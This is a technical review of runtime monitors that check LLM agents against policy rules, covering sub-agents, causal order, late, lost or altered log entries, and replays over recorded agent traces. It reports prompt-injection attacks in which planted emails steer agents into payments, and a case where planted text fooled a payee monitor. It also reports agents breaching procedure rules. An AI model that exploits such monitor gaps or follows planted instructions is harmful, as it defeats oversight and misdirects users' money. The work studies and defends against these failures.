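This breaks R6 because two parallel sub-agents refund the same order. It also breaks R5 at event 4 because refunder 2 relies on an approval that refunder 1 obtained.

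The single-stack monitor for R5 misses the violation at event 4. After event 2, its current bit belongs to refunder 2, the most recent call. Event 3 sets that bit to true, so the refund at event 4 passes. At event 6, the monitor takes refunder 1's saved bit off the stack and makes it current, although refunder 1 has just finished and refunder 2 is still running.

The usual repair is a table with one monitor state for each open sub-agent. The monitor uses the agent's identifier to find the right row, so event 3 changes only refunder 1's bit, and event 4 is a violation because refunder 2's bit is still false. When a sub-agent returns, the monitor deletes its row. The table takes one bit per open agent for each order, as the stack did, plus the identifiers. For a thousand open agents, 64-bit identifiers take 8 kilobytes. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, doesn't separate interleaved tasks by itself,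 and he leaves this repair to whoever deploys it.

R6 also needs shared state, because neither refunder's own events show the conflict. Deleting a sub-agent's refunds when it returns would be a mistake. If refunder 1 refunds order 17 and returns, and refunder 2 started before that return and refunds order 17 afterwards, the two still ran in parallel. The monitor therefore stores the start of each open sub-agent and, for each refunded order:

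- the open sub-agent that refunded it, if there is one;
- the latest return of a sub-agent that refunded it.

A new refund breaks R6 if another open sub-agent has already refunded the order, or if the stored return came after the current sub-agent started. The monitor can delete an order once no sub-agent that refunded it is still open and every open sub-agent started after the stored return. So if a sub-agent runs for a week, the monitor must store every order that other sub-agents refund during that week.

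### One run, two logs

All this assumes that the log lists events in the order they happened. If the agents run on different machines, a collector has to merge their entries into one sequence, and the events may not have happened in that order.

Suppose a fraud checker revokes the approval of order 17 at almost the same moment as the refunder pays, and neither has sent the other a message. The log breaks R1 if the revocation reaches the collector first, but satisfies it if the refund does. The agents did the same things in both cases, and only the network delay differed. R6 has a similar problem with starts and returns, since two sub-agents may seem to overlap in one merged log and to run one after the other in another.

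If two agents each log ten events without exchanging messages, their events can be merged in 184,756 different orders, and the collector records one of them. Timestamps can rule out some of these orders, but only as far as the two machines' clocks agree. Ferrando defines a trace by the order in which events are delivered and does not model clock synchronisation.

### Causal order and vector clocks

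Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, argues that monitors for such systems should use causal order instead. Event e comes causally before event f in any of these cases:

- the same agent performed e before f;
- e is the sending of a message and f is its receipt;
- a chain of such steps leads from e to f.

If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and neither agent could have taken the other's event into account.

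A vector clock records this order. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the system, including itself. It adds 1 to its own counter at each of its events and attaches the whole clock to every message it sends. An agent that receives a message sets each of its counters to the larger of its current value and the value in the message, then adds 1 to its own counter. The counter for agent B therefore shows how many of B's events are in the causal past.

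This lets us check R6 without a merged log. Two sub-agents ran in parallel if neither one's return is in the causal past of the other's start. Suppose refunder 1 has three events: it starts, refunds order 17 and returns. The table lists the counters for main, refunder 1 and refunder 2, in that order.

| Event | Main starts both at once | Main waits for refunder 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunder 1 returns | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |
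| Refunder 2 starts | (2, 0, 1) | (3, 3, 1) |

The return is refunder 1's third event. On the right, refunder 2's first clock has a 3 in the middle position, which counts refunder 1's events, so the return happened before refunder 2 started. On the left, that position is 0, and refunder 1's clock has a 0 for refunder 2 throughout, so the two ran in parallel. If both refund the same order, they break R6.

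With 50 agents and 64-bit counters, each clock takes 400 bytes, and every message carries one. The counters have no fixed upper limit, so memory use isn't strictly bounded, though in practice the length of a run limits the counters. Bollig cites a proof that monitors with finitely many states can't, in general, track the latest values exactly.

Vector clocks cover only the messages that carry them. Bollig assumes that agents have no shared memory, but coding agents often work on the same files. If one agent writes a file and another reads it, the harness would have to treat the write as sending a message and the read as receiving it. Otherwise the clocks will show two events as concurrent even though one influenced the other.

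### Causal Past Logic and the late test failure

Bollig's Causal Past Logic expresses conditions on what has reached one particular agent. It extends ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer writes a workflow for several agents as one program and the framework derives each agent's part. A formula in the logic serves as the condition of a branch or loop, and the agent that owns the branch evaluates it. Apart from "and", "or" and "not", the logic has these operators:

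- *Previous P* means that P held at this agent's preceding event.
- *P since Q* has its usual meaning, but only along one agent's own events.
- *@A(P)* means that P holds at the latest event of agent A in the causal past.
- *@A.x* is the value that the variable x had at that event.

In Bollig's example, a test runner and a security agent check a code change in parallel, and a committer decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge if this formula is true:

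```
    @TestRunner.candidate = candidate
and @Security.candidate = candidate
and @TestRunner(status ≠ failed since status = passed)
and @Security(status ≠ critical since status = cleared)
```

The first two lines prevent a merge based on test results for an older version of the code. The other two require a pass and a clearance with no bad result after them.

Suppose the security agent has cleared the change, the required tests pass, and both reports reach the committer. Another test then fails, and the test runner sends an update. Before the update arrives, the committer receives the merge proposal and evaluates the formula. The latest test-runner event in the committer's causal past is still the pass, so the formula is true and the committer merges. A monitor that read a single log sorted by sending time would find the failure listed before the merge and conclude that the merge should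 have been blocked, even though the committer could not yet have known about the failure.

Two formulas that look equivalent can give different results when an agent hasn't reported yet. A comparison with a missing value counts as false, so "@TestRunner.status ≠ failed" is false before the first report. But "not (@TestRunner.status = failed)" is true, because it negates a false comparison. A committer that checks the second formula could merge before any test has been run.

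To evaluate formulas on the spot, each agent stores a vector clock and two tables. One table holds the truth value of every part of the formula at each agent's latest event in the storing agent's causal past. The other holds the values of the variables that the formula reads from other agents. The committer's formula has 13 parts, counting each "and" separately, and reads one such variable. With four agents, including the orchestrator that sends out the work, each agent stores 52 truth values, four variable values and the vector clock's four counters, however long the run is. It also stores its own variables and a temporary copy of its previous truth values.

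Messages carry the tables as well as the clock. A receiving agent copies the entries about agent B only if the sender's counter for B is higher than its own, so a message that arrives after a newer one can't overwrite newer information.

Bollig proves that the truth value an agent computes at an event always matches the formula's formal meaning there. The proof goes through the events in an order that respects causality. An event other than a receipt adds only itself to the agent's causal past, and the agent updates *since* from its previous value, as the monitor for R1 does. A receipt also adds the sender's past at the time of sending. For each other agent B, the receiver's past and the sender's past each contain an initial stretch of B's events, so the combined past contains the longer stretch. The larger counter gives the length of that stretch, and the table paired with that counter describes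 its last event. Bollig also checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. He has built a prototype but leaves tests on realistic workflows to future work.

The theorem is about the local question of whether the committer may merge, given what has reached it. An auditor who collects all the logs afterwards asks the global question of whether anybody merged code after a test had failed. In the example, the committer was right to merge, even though the auditor correctly reports that a test had failed before the merge. The auditor can also use the clocks to establish that the failure was outside the committer's causal past, so the committer didn't ignore it.

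To make the global rule hold, the project has to synchronise the agents rather than improve the formula, for instance by making the committer wait until all tests have finished. A single gate can enforce R1, the global rule at the refund desk, if revocations and refunds both pass through the gate one at a time, because no revocation can then be in transit when the gate releases a refund.

### Late events

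A monitor that checks a merged log has to allow for entries that arrive late. Such delays are routine when software exports a span only after the operation has ended.

The simplest solution is for the monitor to hold every event for, say, ten seconds, then sort the held events by timestamp before updating its state. At 50 events a second, the buffer holds 500 events. A longer wait catches more late events, but it needs a larger buffer and delays every alarm. An event that arrives after the wait is still out of order.

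*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) objects that waiting can delay an alarm that is already certain. Suppose the monitor has refunds at 10:00, 10:20, 10:50 and 10:55, and an entry from 10:30 is missing. R4 allows three refunds an hour, so the agent has broken it whatever the missing entry contains. But if the 10:55 refund was for order 17, which somebody approved at 10:10, the monitor can't yet tell whether the agent broke R1, because the missing entry might be a revocation.

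Their monitor represents such gaps explicitly, beginning with one gap that covers all time. A timestamped message splits the gap around that moment, and later messages can add detail or remove a gap in which nothing happened. Each part of the rule is true, false or unknown. "True or unknown" is true, because the unknown part can't change the result, while "true and unknown" is unknown.

Filling a gap can turn "unknown" into "true" or "false", but it can't turn "true" into "false" or "false" into "true". This holds for each logical operator, and so for every formula built from them. The monitor can therefore report R4's violation at once and will never have to withdraw it. Basin and colleagues also prove that the monitor reports every violation if nothing fails and every message eventually arrives.

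The monitor has to keep a larger state because it stores values for the parts of the rule at many different times, including gaps. The prototype handled hundreds to thousands of events a second, depending on the rule, which would be more than enough for a refund desk.

The monitor can treat a gap in the log as empty only when it can rule out a missing entry. If every agent numbers its events, entries 6 and 7 from the same agent show that none of its events are missing between them. But when an agent has nothing to log, the monitor can't rule out a late or missing entry, so the agent should regularly send a message that nothing has happened.

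The verdicts are also no more reliable than the timestamps. *Runtime Verification of Traces Under Recording Uncertainty* covers recorders that capture values but not their exact times, and it also uses three truth values. If an approval and a refund carry the same timestamp in whole seconds, and nothing else shows which came first, R1's verdict should be "unknown".

A monitor can also report a verdict on the entries it has and correct it later, provided it has saved states to return to. If it saves its state every 100 events and keeps the events themselves for an hour, it can insert an entry that is up to an hour late and recompute everything after it. Alarms stay fast, but the monitor uses more memory the further back it may have to go. This method suits an audit but not a gate, because a gate can't recall a refund it has released. When R1 is unknown, the gate has to hold the refund until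 the gap closes, or reject it.

### Missing events

Some entries never arrive. *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces* (Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister) lists network problems, partial instrumentation, sampling and logging failures as causes. In the worst case, the monitor can't detect the loss.

Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, work out which verdicts can still be trusted when the trace is damaged. They call a verdict *trustworthy* if a monitor that reaches it on the damaged trace would also have reached it on the original. For the rule "eventually a lookup finds order 17", the verdict "satisfied" is trustworthy when events may be lost, because losing events can't create a lookup. The verdict "open" is not trustworthy, because the lookup may be among the lost events.

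For "violated", the test is whether additional events could ever repair a violation. If they can't, a violation in the incomplete trace was also a violation in the full one. Checking the loss of a single event is enough, because a verdict that survives one loss also survives the next. For the refund desk, this gives:

| Rule | Can a lost event cause a false alarm? | Can a lost event hide a violation? |
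|---|---|---|
| R1, prior approval | yes, a lost approval | yes, a lost refund or revocation |
| R2, checked at the end | yes, a lost confirmation | yes, a lost refund |
| R3, known account | yes, a lost lookup | yes, a lost refund |
| R4, three an hour | no | yes, a lost refund |
| R5, own approval | yes, a lost approval | yes, a lost refund |
| R6, no double refund | only a lost start or return | yes, a lost refund |

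When a log can lose events, the absence of an event never shows that it didn't happen. Kauffman and colleagues prove that the only rules whose verdicts all still hold after events are lost are those that can never reach a final verdict. R2 without a deadline is one of these rules, because its verdict is "open" for every trace.

Other kinds of damage affect different rules. If a logging program sends an entry twice after a network error, R4 may count one refund as two and raise a false alarm. Unique event identifiers prevent this. Reordering events can easily change the verdict on R1, but not on "eventually a lookup finds order 17". If single entries can be lost, duplicated or replaced, any trace can turn into any other, and only guarantees about the channel will help. One such guarantee is that the channel delivers important messages reliably, though it may drop others. If the shop has this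 guarantee for approvals, revocations and refunds, R1's verdicts stay correct even if half the remaining log disappears.

Other definitions of a trustworthy verdict don't all seem to be equivalent. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) proposes a logic for comparing them. The logic separates the events so far from future events and lets noise change only the events so far, because a monitor's log can't misrecord events that haven't happened yet.

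A monitor does much better if it can detect the gaps, for instance from missing sequence numbers. Ferrando's system marks a monitor as out of step after a delivery gap, so that nobody relies on its old state. Some rules recover without help. After a gap, R1's bit for an order is unknown until the next approval or revocation of that order. R4 recovers within an hour, once the gap has left the window. R3 may never recover completely, but a new lookup settles it for any account the agent wants to pay. Whether the agent broke a rule during the gap remains unknown.

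Some systems deliberately skip events to reduce monitoring overhead. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) shows how to build a monitor for rules that a finite automaton can check. This monitor never raises a false alarm, and no other monitor with that guarantee is better at detecting violations. It is useful for an audit with few people to follow up alarms. A gate must instead never miss a violation, so it should hold a refund unless the rules would allow it whatever the skipped events were.

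### Filtered logs

Teams also remove events or fields before the log reaches the monitor, either to save work or to protect private data. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when this is safe. Let view(h) be what remains of a history h after filtering, and let answer(h) be the correct verdict on the full history. The filter is sufficient for the rule if, for all histories h and h′ that can occur,

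view(h) = view(h′) implies answer(h) = answer(h′).

Ferrando proves that an exact monitor for the filtered log exists if and only if any two histories that produce the same filtered log have the same answer.

If a monitor reads only the view and is always right, two histories with the same view must have the same correct answer, because the monitor gives both the same answer. Conversely, if the condition holds, a monitor can answer each view with the correct answer for any history that produces it, since all such histories have the same correct answer. The earlier arguments about memory work the same way, with the monitor's stored state in place of the filtered log.

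The filter can fail this test even if it removes only events that the rule never mentions. Ferrando's rule that a repair needs an approval at most six steps back is an example, if the filter drops diagnostic checks:

```
history 1:  approval, 2 checks, repair     approval 3 steps back: allowed
history 2:  approval, 8 checks, repair     approval 9 steps back: too old
view:       approval, repair               1 step back in both cases
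```

A monitor for the view can't give the correct verdict on both histories. Blocking every repair would be safe, but it would also block the repair in the first history. The shop could instead number the steps before filtering and keep the numbers on the remaining events, or set the limit in minutes and keep the timestamps.

Removing a field can cause the same problem. Without order numbers, "approve 17, refund 18" looks the same as "approve 17, refund 17", although R1 treats them differently. But the monitor for R1 doesn't need the password or signature of the person who approved the refund, as long as a trusted program has checked it and recorded the result.

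The condition covers only histories that can occur, so a guarantee from the harness can make a filter safe. If the harness never allows more than five events between an approval and the next repair, every approval is recent enough, and dropping the checks doesn't change any answer. If someone relaxes that limit, the filter becomes unsafe even though neither the filter nor the rule has changed.

### Altered records

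Everything above treats errors as accidents. Someone with access to the log may also add an approval after the fact or delete a refund. A hash chain like the one for the stored stack makes such edits detectable. The harness computes

h(k) = hash(h(k − 1), event k)

after each event and regularly sends the latest value to an auditor. An altered log no longer leads to the hash the auditor holds. The auditor's copy is essential, because anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all the hashes in it.

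A hash chain is slow to check. An auditor who holds the hash after 1,000 events and receives the hash after 1,000,000 must process the 999,000 events in between to confirm that the new log extends the old one. A tree of hashes makes this check much shorter. The harness hashes the events in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on up to a single root. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses such trees.

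Suppose the auditor holds the root for the first four events of the refund desk, and the desk has now logged all ten:

```
a = hash over events 1 to 4      b = hash over events 5 to 8
c = hash over events 9 and 10

old root = a
new root = hash(hash(a, b), c)
```

The shop sends b and c to show that the new log extends the old one. The auditor combines them with the stored a and compares the result with the new root. If somebody had changed event 4 in the meantime, the shop would have to find a different set of hashes that leads from a to the new root, which is practically impossible with a good hash function. For a million events, such a proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A proof that a particular refund is in the log is about as short. The harness needs to store at most about 20 hashes to add new events.

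The shop could still keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. Each auditor would receive valid proofs, and they would discover the fraud only by comparing the roots they received.

Hashes detect changes to events already in the log, but not events that nobody logged or that were false when the harness wrote them. If the refunder pays through a connection that bypasses the harness, the refund isn't in the log, so no hash covers it. A false "approve 17" is hashed in the same way as a true one. To find a missing refund, the shop has to compare the log with a record that the agent and its harness don't control, such as the bank's list of payments.

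In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues likewise separate how a record was created from how well it is protected against modification. They found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering in the 71 works they reviewed.

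## Replay experiments: monitors run over recorded agent traces

In a replay experiment, researchers run a monitor over recorded traces and compare its verdicts with labels that mark the harmful runs. This lets them estimate, with little effort, how often agents break R1 and how many harmless runs the monitor would flag. A proof can show that the monitor applies R1 correctly to every possible trace, but it can't provide these rates. Anyone with the traces can repeat the test.

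### Up to the first block

Suppose the shop replays last month's logs to see what a new gate would have done. If the gate would have blocked nothing in a session, the session would have gone the same way, provided nothing else changed. If the gate ends a session at the first block, the log shows everything up to that point, and the shop only has to decide how to count a session that ends early. But if the gate blocks a call and lets the agent continue, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next. The agent might have asked for approval, given up, or split a large refund into two small ones.

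In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,200 runs of an agent in a command-line sandbox and evaluated two gates that refuse risky commands but let the agent try again. A gate was acceptable only if at most 25% of runs ended in harm. Because the log doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, it could only narrow the harm rate to between 24.4% and 34.5% for the first gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the second. Both ranges include 25%, so the log alone couldn't establish whether either gate was acceptable. With the gates actually running, the rates were 28.8% and 16.5%. Treating every blocked run as if it had ended at the block gives a rate of just under 24.5% for the first gate, which would have led to its being wrongly accepted.

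Telling the agent about the gate may also change its behavior. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the prompt, the agent abandoned more runs than the replay had predicted.

They closed the gap by saving the state of the sandbox and rerunning only the blocked runs from there. To diagnose failures, *ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly restores the state before a chosen step, substitutes a different action and lets the same agent continue. Both methods show how the agent reacts, but unlike a plain replay, which needs only the log, they have to run the agent again in an environment that a program can restore.

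### The recorded traces

Four public collections supply most of the traces.

- **AgentDojo** tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or another text that the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, in four groups called banking, slack, travel and workspace. It comes with about 36,700 recorded runs, each labelled by whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task.
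- **STAC** contains 483 attacks made of tool calls that look harmless one by one. According to *STAC* (2025), 85% of the chains have only two or three tool calls, and the conversations leading up to them are synthetic.
- **R-Judge** has 571 agent records, 301 labelled unsafe and 270 safe.
- **tau2-bench** has customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, each with a written policy. It labels whether the task succeeded but contains no attacks.

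Many of the models that produced these traces are old. The detailed AgentDojo results below come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the tau2-bench traces come from Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, all released in 2025. The percentages may not hold for newer agents, because they depend on which tools a model calls and how easily an attacker can mislead it. A monitor's verdict on a given trace does not depend on which model produced it. The traces are also mostly short, and none of the collections tests nested or parallel sub-agents, so the replays do not test R5 or R6.

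### Five generic rules

Kekatos and colleagues wanted rules that would work on any agent without adjustment. They defined five classes of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- moving money;
- sending data out;
- changing a setting or operating a device.

Each class has the same rule as R1 without the revocations: always, if an action of this class happens, then once an approval.

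To apply the rules, a program first has to turn tool calls into events. Theirs looks for keywords in the tool's name. A name that contains "transfer" counts as moving money, and one that contains "confirm" counts as an approval. The program drops all other calls, and for these five rules it also drops the arguments. One STAC chain consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`, which become

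```
approval
deletion
```

so the monitor reports no violation. Every chain in STAC is an attack, so this is a miss. The "approval" was a call that the agent itself made, and the keyword doesn't establish that anybody entitled to approve was involved.

On STAC, the team's own monitor flagged the final harmful call in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. Most of the missed chains ended in an action outside the five classes, such as changing a calendar. VeriMon, DejaVu and the first-order monitor MonPoly, which the team used without modification, flagged the same 347 chains. This agreement is good evidence that the programs evaluate the rule correctly, but it does not test the keywords, because all four monitors read the same converted events. MonPoly needed at most 14 megabytes of memory and processed at least 52,000 events a second.

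Kekatos and colleagues describe this MonPoly check only for STAC, so the AgentDojo figures appear to come from their own program. Of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, it flagged 1,354, or 70.1%. It also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, a false alarm rate of 29.3%. With so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval goes from 22.0% to 37.8%. The average hides large differences between the groups:

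| AgentDojo group | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| All four | 70.1% | 29.3% |

In the banking group, the monitor flags nearly everything. Across the 22 models with recorded runs and no extra defence, detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and false alarm rates from 16.7% to 34.8%.

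When attacks are rare, a false alarm rate near 30% means that most alarms are false. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 sessions and attackers succeed in ten of them. At these rates, the monitor would flag seven of the ten attacks and about 2,930 harmless sessions, so a person reviewing the alarms would find one attack in roughly 420. Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic rules suitable for sorting runs for human review but not for use as a gate.

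The keywords also caused errors. The first list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also appears in "slack". Every call to `invite_user_to_slack` therefore counted as an approval and suppressed all later alarms in that run. The team found this error and a related one after seeing results. Correcting both raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. The corrected keywords matched the team's hand labels for 47 of 54 tool names. Other reasonable ways of sorting the tools gave detection rates between 69.0% and 79.9% and false alarm rates between 26.0% and 43.9%, and the two rates mostly rose together.

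### No approvals and no clock

The five rules are temporal, but on AgentDojo they didn't work as temporal rules. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval event. "Once an approval" is therefore false at every event, and the rule shrinks:

```
written:        always, if a risky action, then once an approval
on AgentDojo:   always, no risky action
```

A list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. Such a list can't separate attacks from ordinary work, because users also ask agents to send emails and move money. STAC is hardly better, since only 6 of its 483 chains contain approval calls.

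AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge also lack real timestamps and record only the order of calls, so they can't be used to test a limit like R4 or an approval that lapses after 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to try such rules. In one, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and reported a violation at 48 hours. This shows that the rule language can express time limits, but not that such rules catch attacks.

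A better parser wouldn't recover the approvals. An AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, so the user never gets a turn to approve what the agent proposes. STAC has several user turns, and 39 of its chains contain a user message that clearly grants permission. Only three of those chains have the permission before the harmful call, where it could have affected a gate's decision.

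As a control, the team examined 1,980 traces from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, in which the policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of these traces, the user gave explicit permission before the change. So the attack collections lack approvals because of how people built them, and a new collection could include them. Tau-bench can't serve as that collection because it contains no attacks.

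### A rule about payees

AgentDojo records account numbers, which is enough for a payee rule close to R3 that allows a transfer only if the payee appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in structured account data. For example, two runs in the banking group make the same three calls: read the inbox, get past transactions, and send money. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the account number also appears among the past transactions. In the second, an email contains planted instructions with an account number that appears nowhere else. The last call alone doesn't show which run is the attack, but the payee rule allows only the first transfer.

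Kekatos and colleagues compared it with the generic rule about moving money, and did the same for emails to people outside the user's contacts:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace, any email sent | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

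The banking rates here are lower than in the table by group because they cover a single rule. The payee rule nearly halves the false alarms and loses about a ninth of the detections. This is an improvement, and it comes from the history of the trace. But there were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% means six false alarms instead of eleven.

Across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from the recorded models, the payee rule removed 75 of the generic rule's false alarms and added none. The team reports a p-value of about 10⁻²³, but this means less than it seems to because the payee rule could not have added an alarm. It can only flag transfers, and the generic rule already flags all of them. The size and consistency of the effect are more useful findings. False alarms fell for 20 of 22 models and stayed the same for the other two.

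The improvement is smaller when all five rules run together. Across all four groups, with the models pooled, refining two of the rules lowered the false alarm rate only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because a harmless run that no longer breaks the payee rule may still break another.

### When the alarm comes

An alarm helps a gate only if it comes no later than the harmful call. On the successful AgentDojo attacks, the five generic rules raised their first alarm

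- before the last harmful call in 52.4% of cases;
- at that call in 17.7%;
- never in 29.9%.

When the alarm came early, the median lead was one tool call and the longest was 13. A gate that holds each call while the monitor checks it could in principle act on the second group as well as the first.

The 52.4% figure probably overstates how often the monitor recognised an attack in advance. The generic rules fire on any transfer or outgoing email, and in many runs the agent also does some of the user's legitimate work, so an early alarm may be about a harmless action that came before the attack. On STAC, where the chains lead up to one harmful call at the end, the alarm came early in only 11.8% of all chains and at the last call in 61.5%.

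### Planted text in the monitor's history

The payee rule uses the trace to determine which payees are known, but an attacker can write part of the trace. Kekatos and colleagues tested whether planted text could make the monitor treat an attacker's account as a known payee, and it could in most of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. The weakness was in how the monitor read the log and did not involve the language model.

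Their fix is to trust a value only if it came in the response to a lookup the agent actually issued, so text that merely resembles a tool result no longer counts. This completely removed the tested weakness and left detection and false alarms unchanged. It would not help against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup or who can forge the lookup itself.

The original rule and the repaired one gave identical results when there was no attacker, so a team that tests its rules only on ordinary traces would not find out which one it had. The refund desk's wording of R3 already requires that a lookup returned the account, but the shop still has to make sure its monitor checks this by the call's identifier and not by how the text looks.

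### A record with twelve fields

To make rules about history testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event carry twelve fields. For the refund desk, they would serve roughly these purposes:

| Field | Purpose at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | the hourly limit in R4 |
| `actor` | which agent obtained an approval, for R5 |
| `tool`, `action`, `object` | what happened, and to which order |
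| `recipient` | the account that gets the money, for R3 |
| `source` | where a value such as the account number came from |
| `approval_id` | which approval covers a refund, for R1 |
| `session_id` | whether a contact or approval is older than the session |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | whether an order was locked before and after a call |
| `trust_domain` | whether a value comes from a trusted system or from outside text |

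AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge supply the tool and action, and partly supply the object and recipient. All three lack the timestamp, approval identifier, session identifier, both states and the trust domain. The harness has these values when it makes a call, so recording them should take little extra work. However, the `approval_id` column will be empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything.

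Some rules need more than these minimum fields. None of the fields is an event number, so a monitor can't use them to detect a missing entry. R6 also needs events for the start and return of each sub-agent. A field marking the harmful step is useful too. For a gate that stops the agent, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% with that field and at most 15.9% without it, because without it they couldn't tell whether the harm came before or after the stop.

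### ContrAgent

The rules in ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, are domain-specific. Each is a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about the agent. For instance, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies a valid refund limit, and the guarantee that the agent stays within it. If the service fails, ContrAgent reports the failure as a broken assumption rather than the agent's fault.

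The formulas use a fixed set of simple tests. Some check a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the agent called a tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. Others compare a number with a limit. For example, a contract might require approval and cap refunds at 42 dollars. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of 50 dollars, the numeric test fails and the contract is permanently violated before any money moves. Counters outside the formula hold counts and totals, so the formula needs only a finite automaton, which ContrAgent steps through by rewriting.

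A language model drafts the contracts from policy documents, a program translates them back into English, and people review them. ContrAgent also searches the finished set for contracts that can't all be satisfied at once. On AgentDojo, checking a call took a median of 0.16 milliseconds. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which publishes the software ContrAgent is derived from.

In the AgentDojo replay, the contracts treat a value as untrusted if a tool result introduced it and the user never mentioned it. The monitor blocks a call with side effects if its target is untrusted and is not one of the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, the monitor lowered the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. On GPT-4o with AgentDojo's main attack, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer harmless task.

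These results look far better than those of the generic rules, but the monitor took its set of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task. A shop has no reference solution for the next customer's request, so it would have to build that set another way and would probably get more false alarms. The replay also counts every blocked attack as stopped, a shortcut that made harm look too low in the sandbox experiment by Zhao and colleagues. It counts every blocked task as failed, which may make the gate look worse than it is, since an agent can recover from a block.

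Xiao and colleagues report even lower attack rates, 1.7% over all models and 0.79% on GPT-4o, for contracts that a program mined from the recorded attacks. These contracts contain details such as the attackers' addresses, and the team scored them on the same attacks. The researchers acknowledge this and call the result a diagnostic. It shows that contracts can describe these attacks, but not what the attack rate would be for other attacks.

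The contracts without mining missed some attacks, and 82% of those involved no malicious tool call, so no rule about tool calls can catch them. Some only distracted the agent, and others affected only the text of its reply.

### Two very different scores on R-Judge

On R-Judge, the five generic rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent reached an F1 score of 91.8% on the same 571 records. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged records that are really unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the monitor flags. The two published figures are different measures, but the counts allow a fair comparison:

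| Rule set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rules, Kekatos and colleagues | 61.7% | 23.6% | 34% |
| ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues | 97.0% | 87.0% | 91.8% |

The two systems use different rules. Better monitoring technology doesn't explain the gap, since both evaluate temporal rules exactly as written. Kekatos and colleagues chose five kinds of action without looking at any benchmark's tool names, and they attribute the low detection to cases that are unsafe because of what a text means, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy. Xiao and colleagues wrote their contracts from R-Judge's list of risk types, which is also the basis for the labels. Under one contract that contributed much to the result, an agent that has read untrusted content needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. Their vocabulary can also match patterns in messages, which the generic rules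 of Kekatos and colleagues ignore.

The 91.8% measures how well rules can express a known list of risks, on records collected to illustrate that list. Writing rules from a policy is legitimate, and a company would do the same with its own policy, but a stricter test would be to write the contracts from R-Judge's list and score them on a different collection of records.

A replay on SOPBench, a benchmark about following standard operating procedures, comes closer to what a company would do. Xiao and colleagues compiled contracts from the published procedures and ran them as a monitor over traces from 23 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. The false alarm rate stayed below 1% for 19 of the models and reached 4.5% at most. The monitor caught about 75% of unsafe traces overall and between 54.7% and 100% depending on the model, though the highest figures are based on a handful of unsafe traces.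 To find out why it missed the rest, the team took 5,435 of the unsafe traces and gave the monitor the correct answer to the most influential single test, whether the action the task was about had succeeded. Detection rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so the monitor missed unsafe traces mainly because it lacked the necessary rules rather than because it misread events.

### Right result, wrong procedure

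Tau2-bench normally scores only the final state of the database. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 of its traces against 37 policy rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and call order. Each agent attempts every task four times. Claude 3.7 got all four attempts right on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it did not follow all the rules in all four attempts on any of those tasks.

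This result depends almost entirely on one rule. The policies forbid writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 did so in 97% to 99% of its successful traces. Without that rule, the share of tasks that were right and free of violations in all four attempts rises from zero to 59% for the shop, 26% for the airline and 19% for the telecom company. The shop figure is nearly the same as the share it got right when violations are ignored. A count of runs with "at least one violation" is therefore of little use without the rule they broke. Other violations were more serious. In 46% of its successful telecom traces, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

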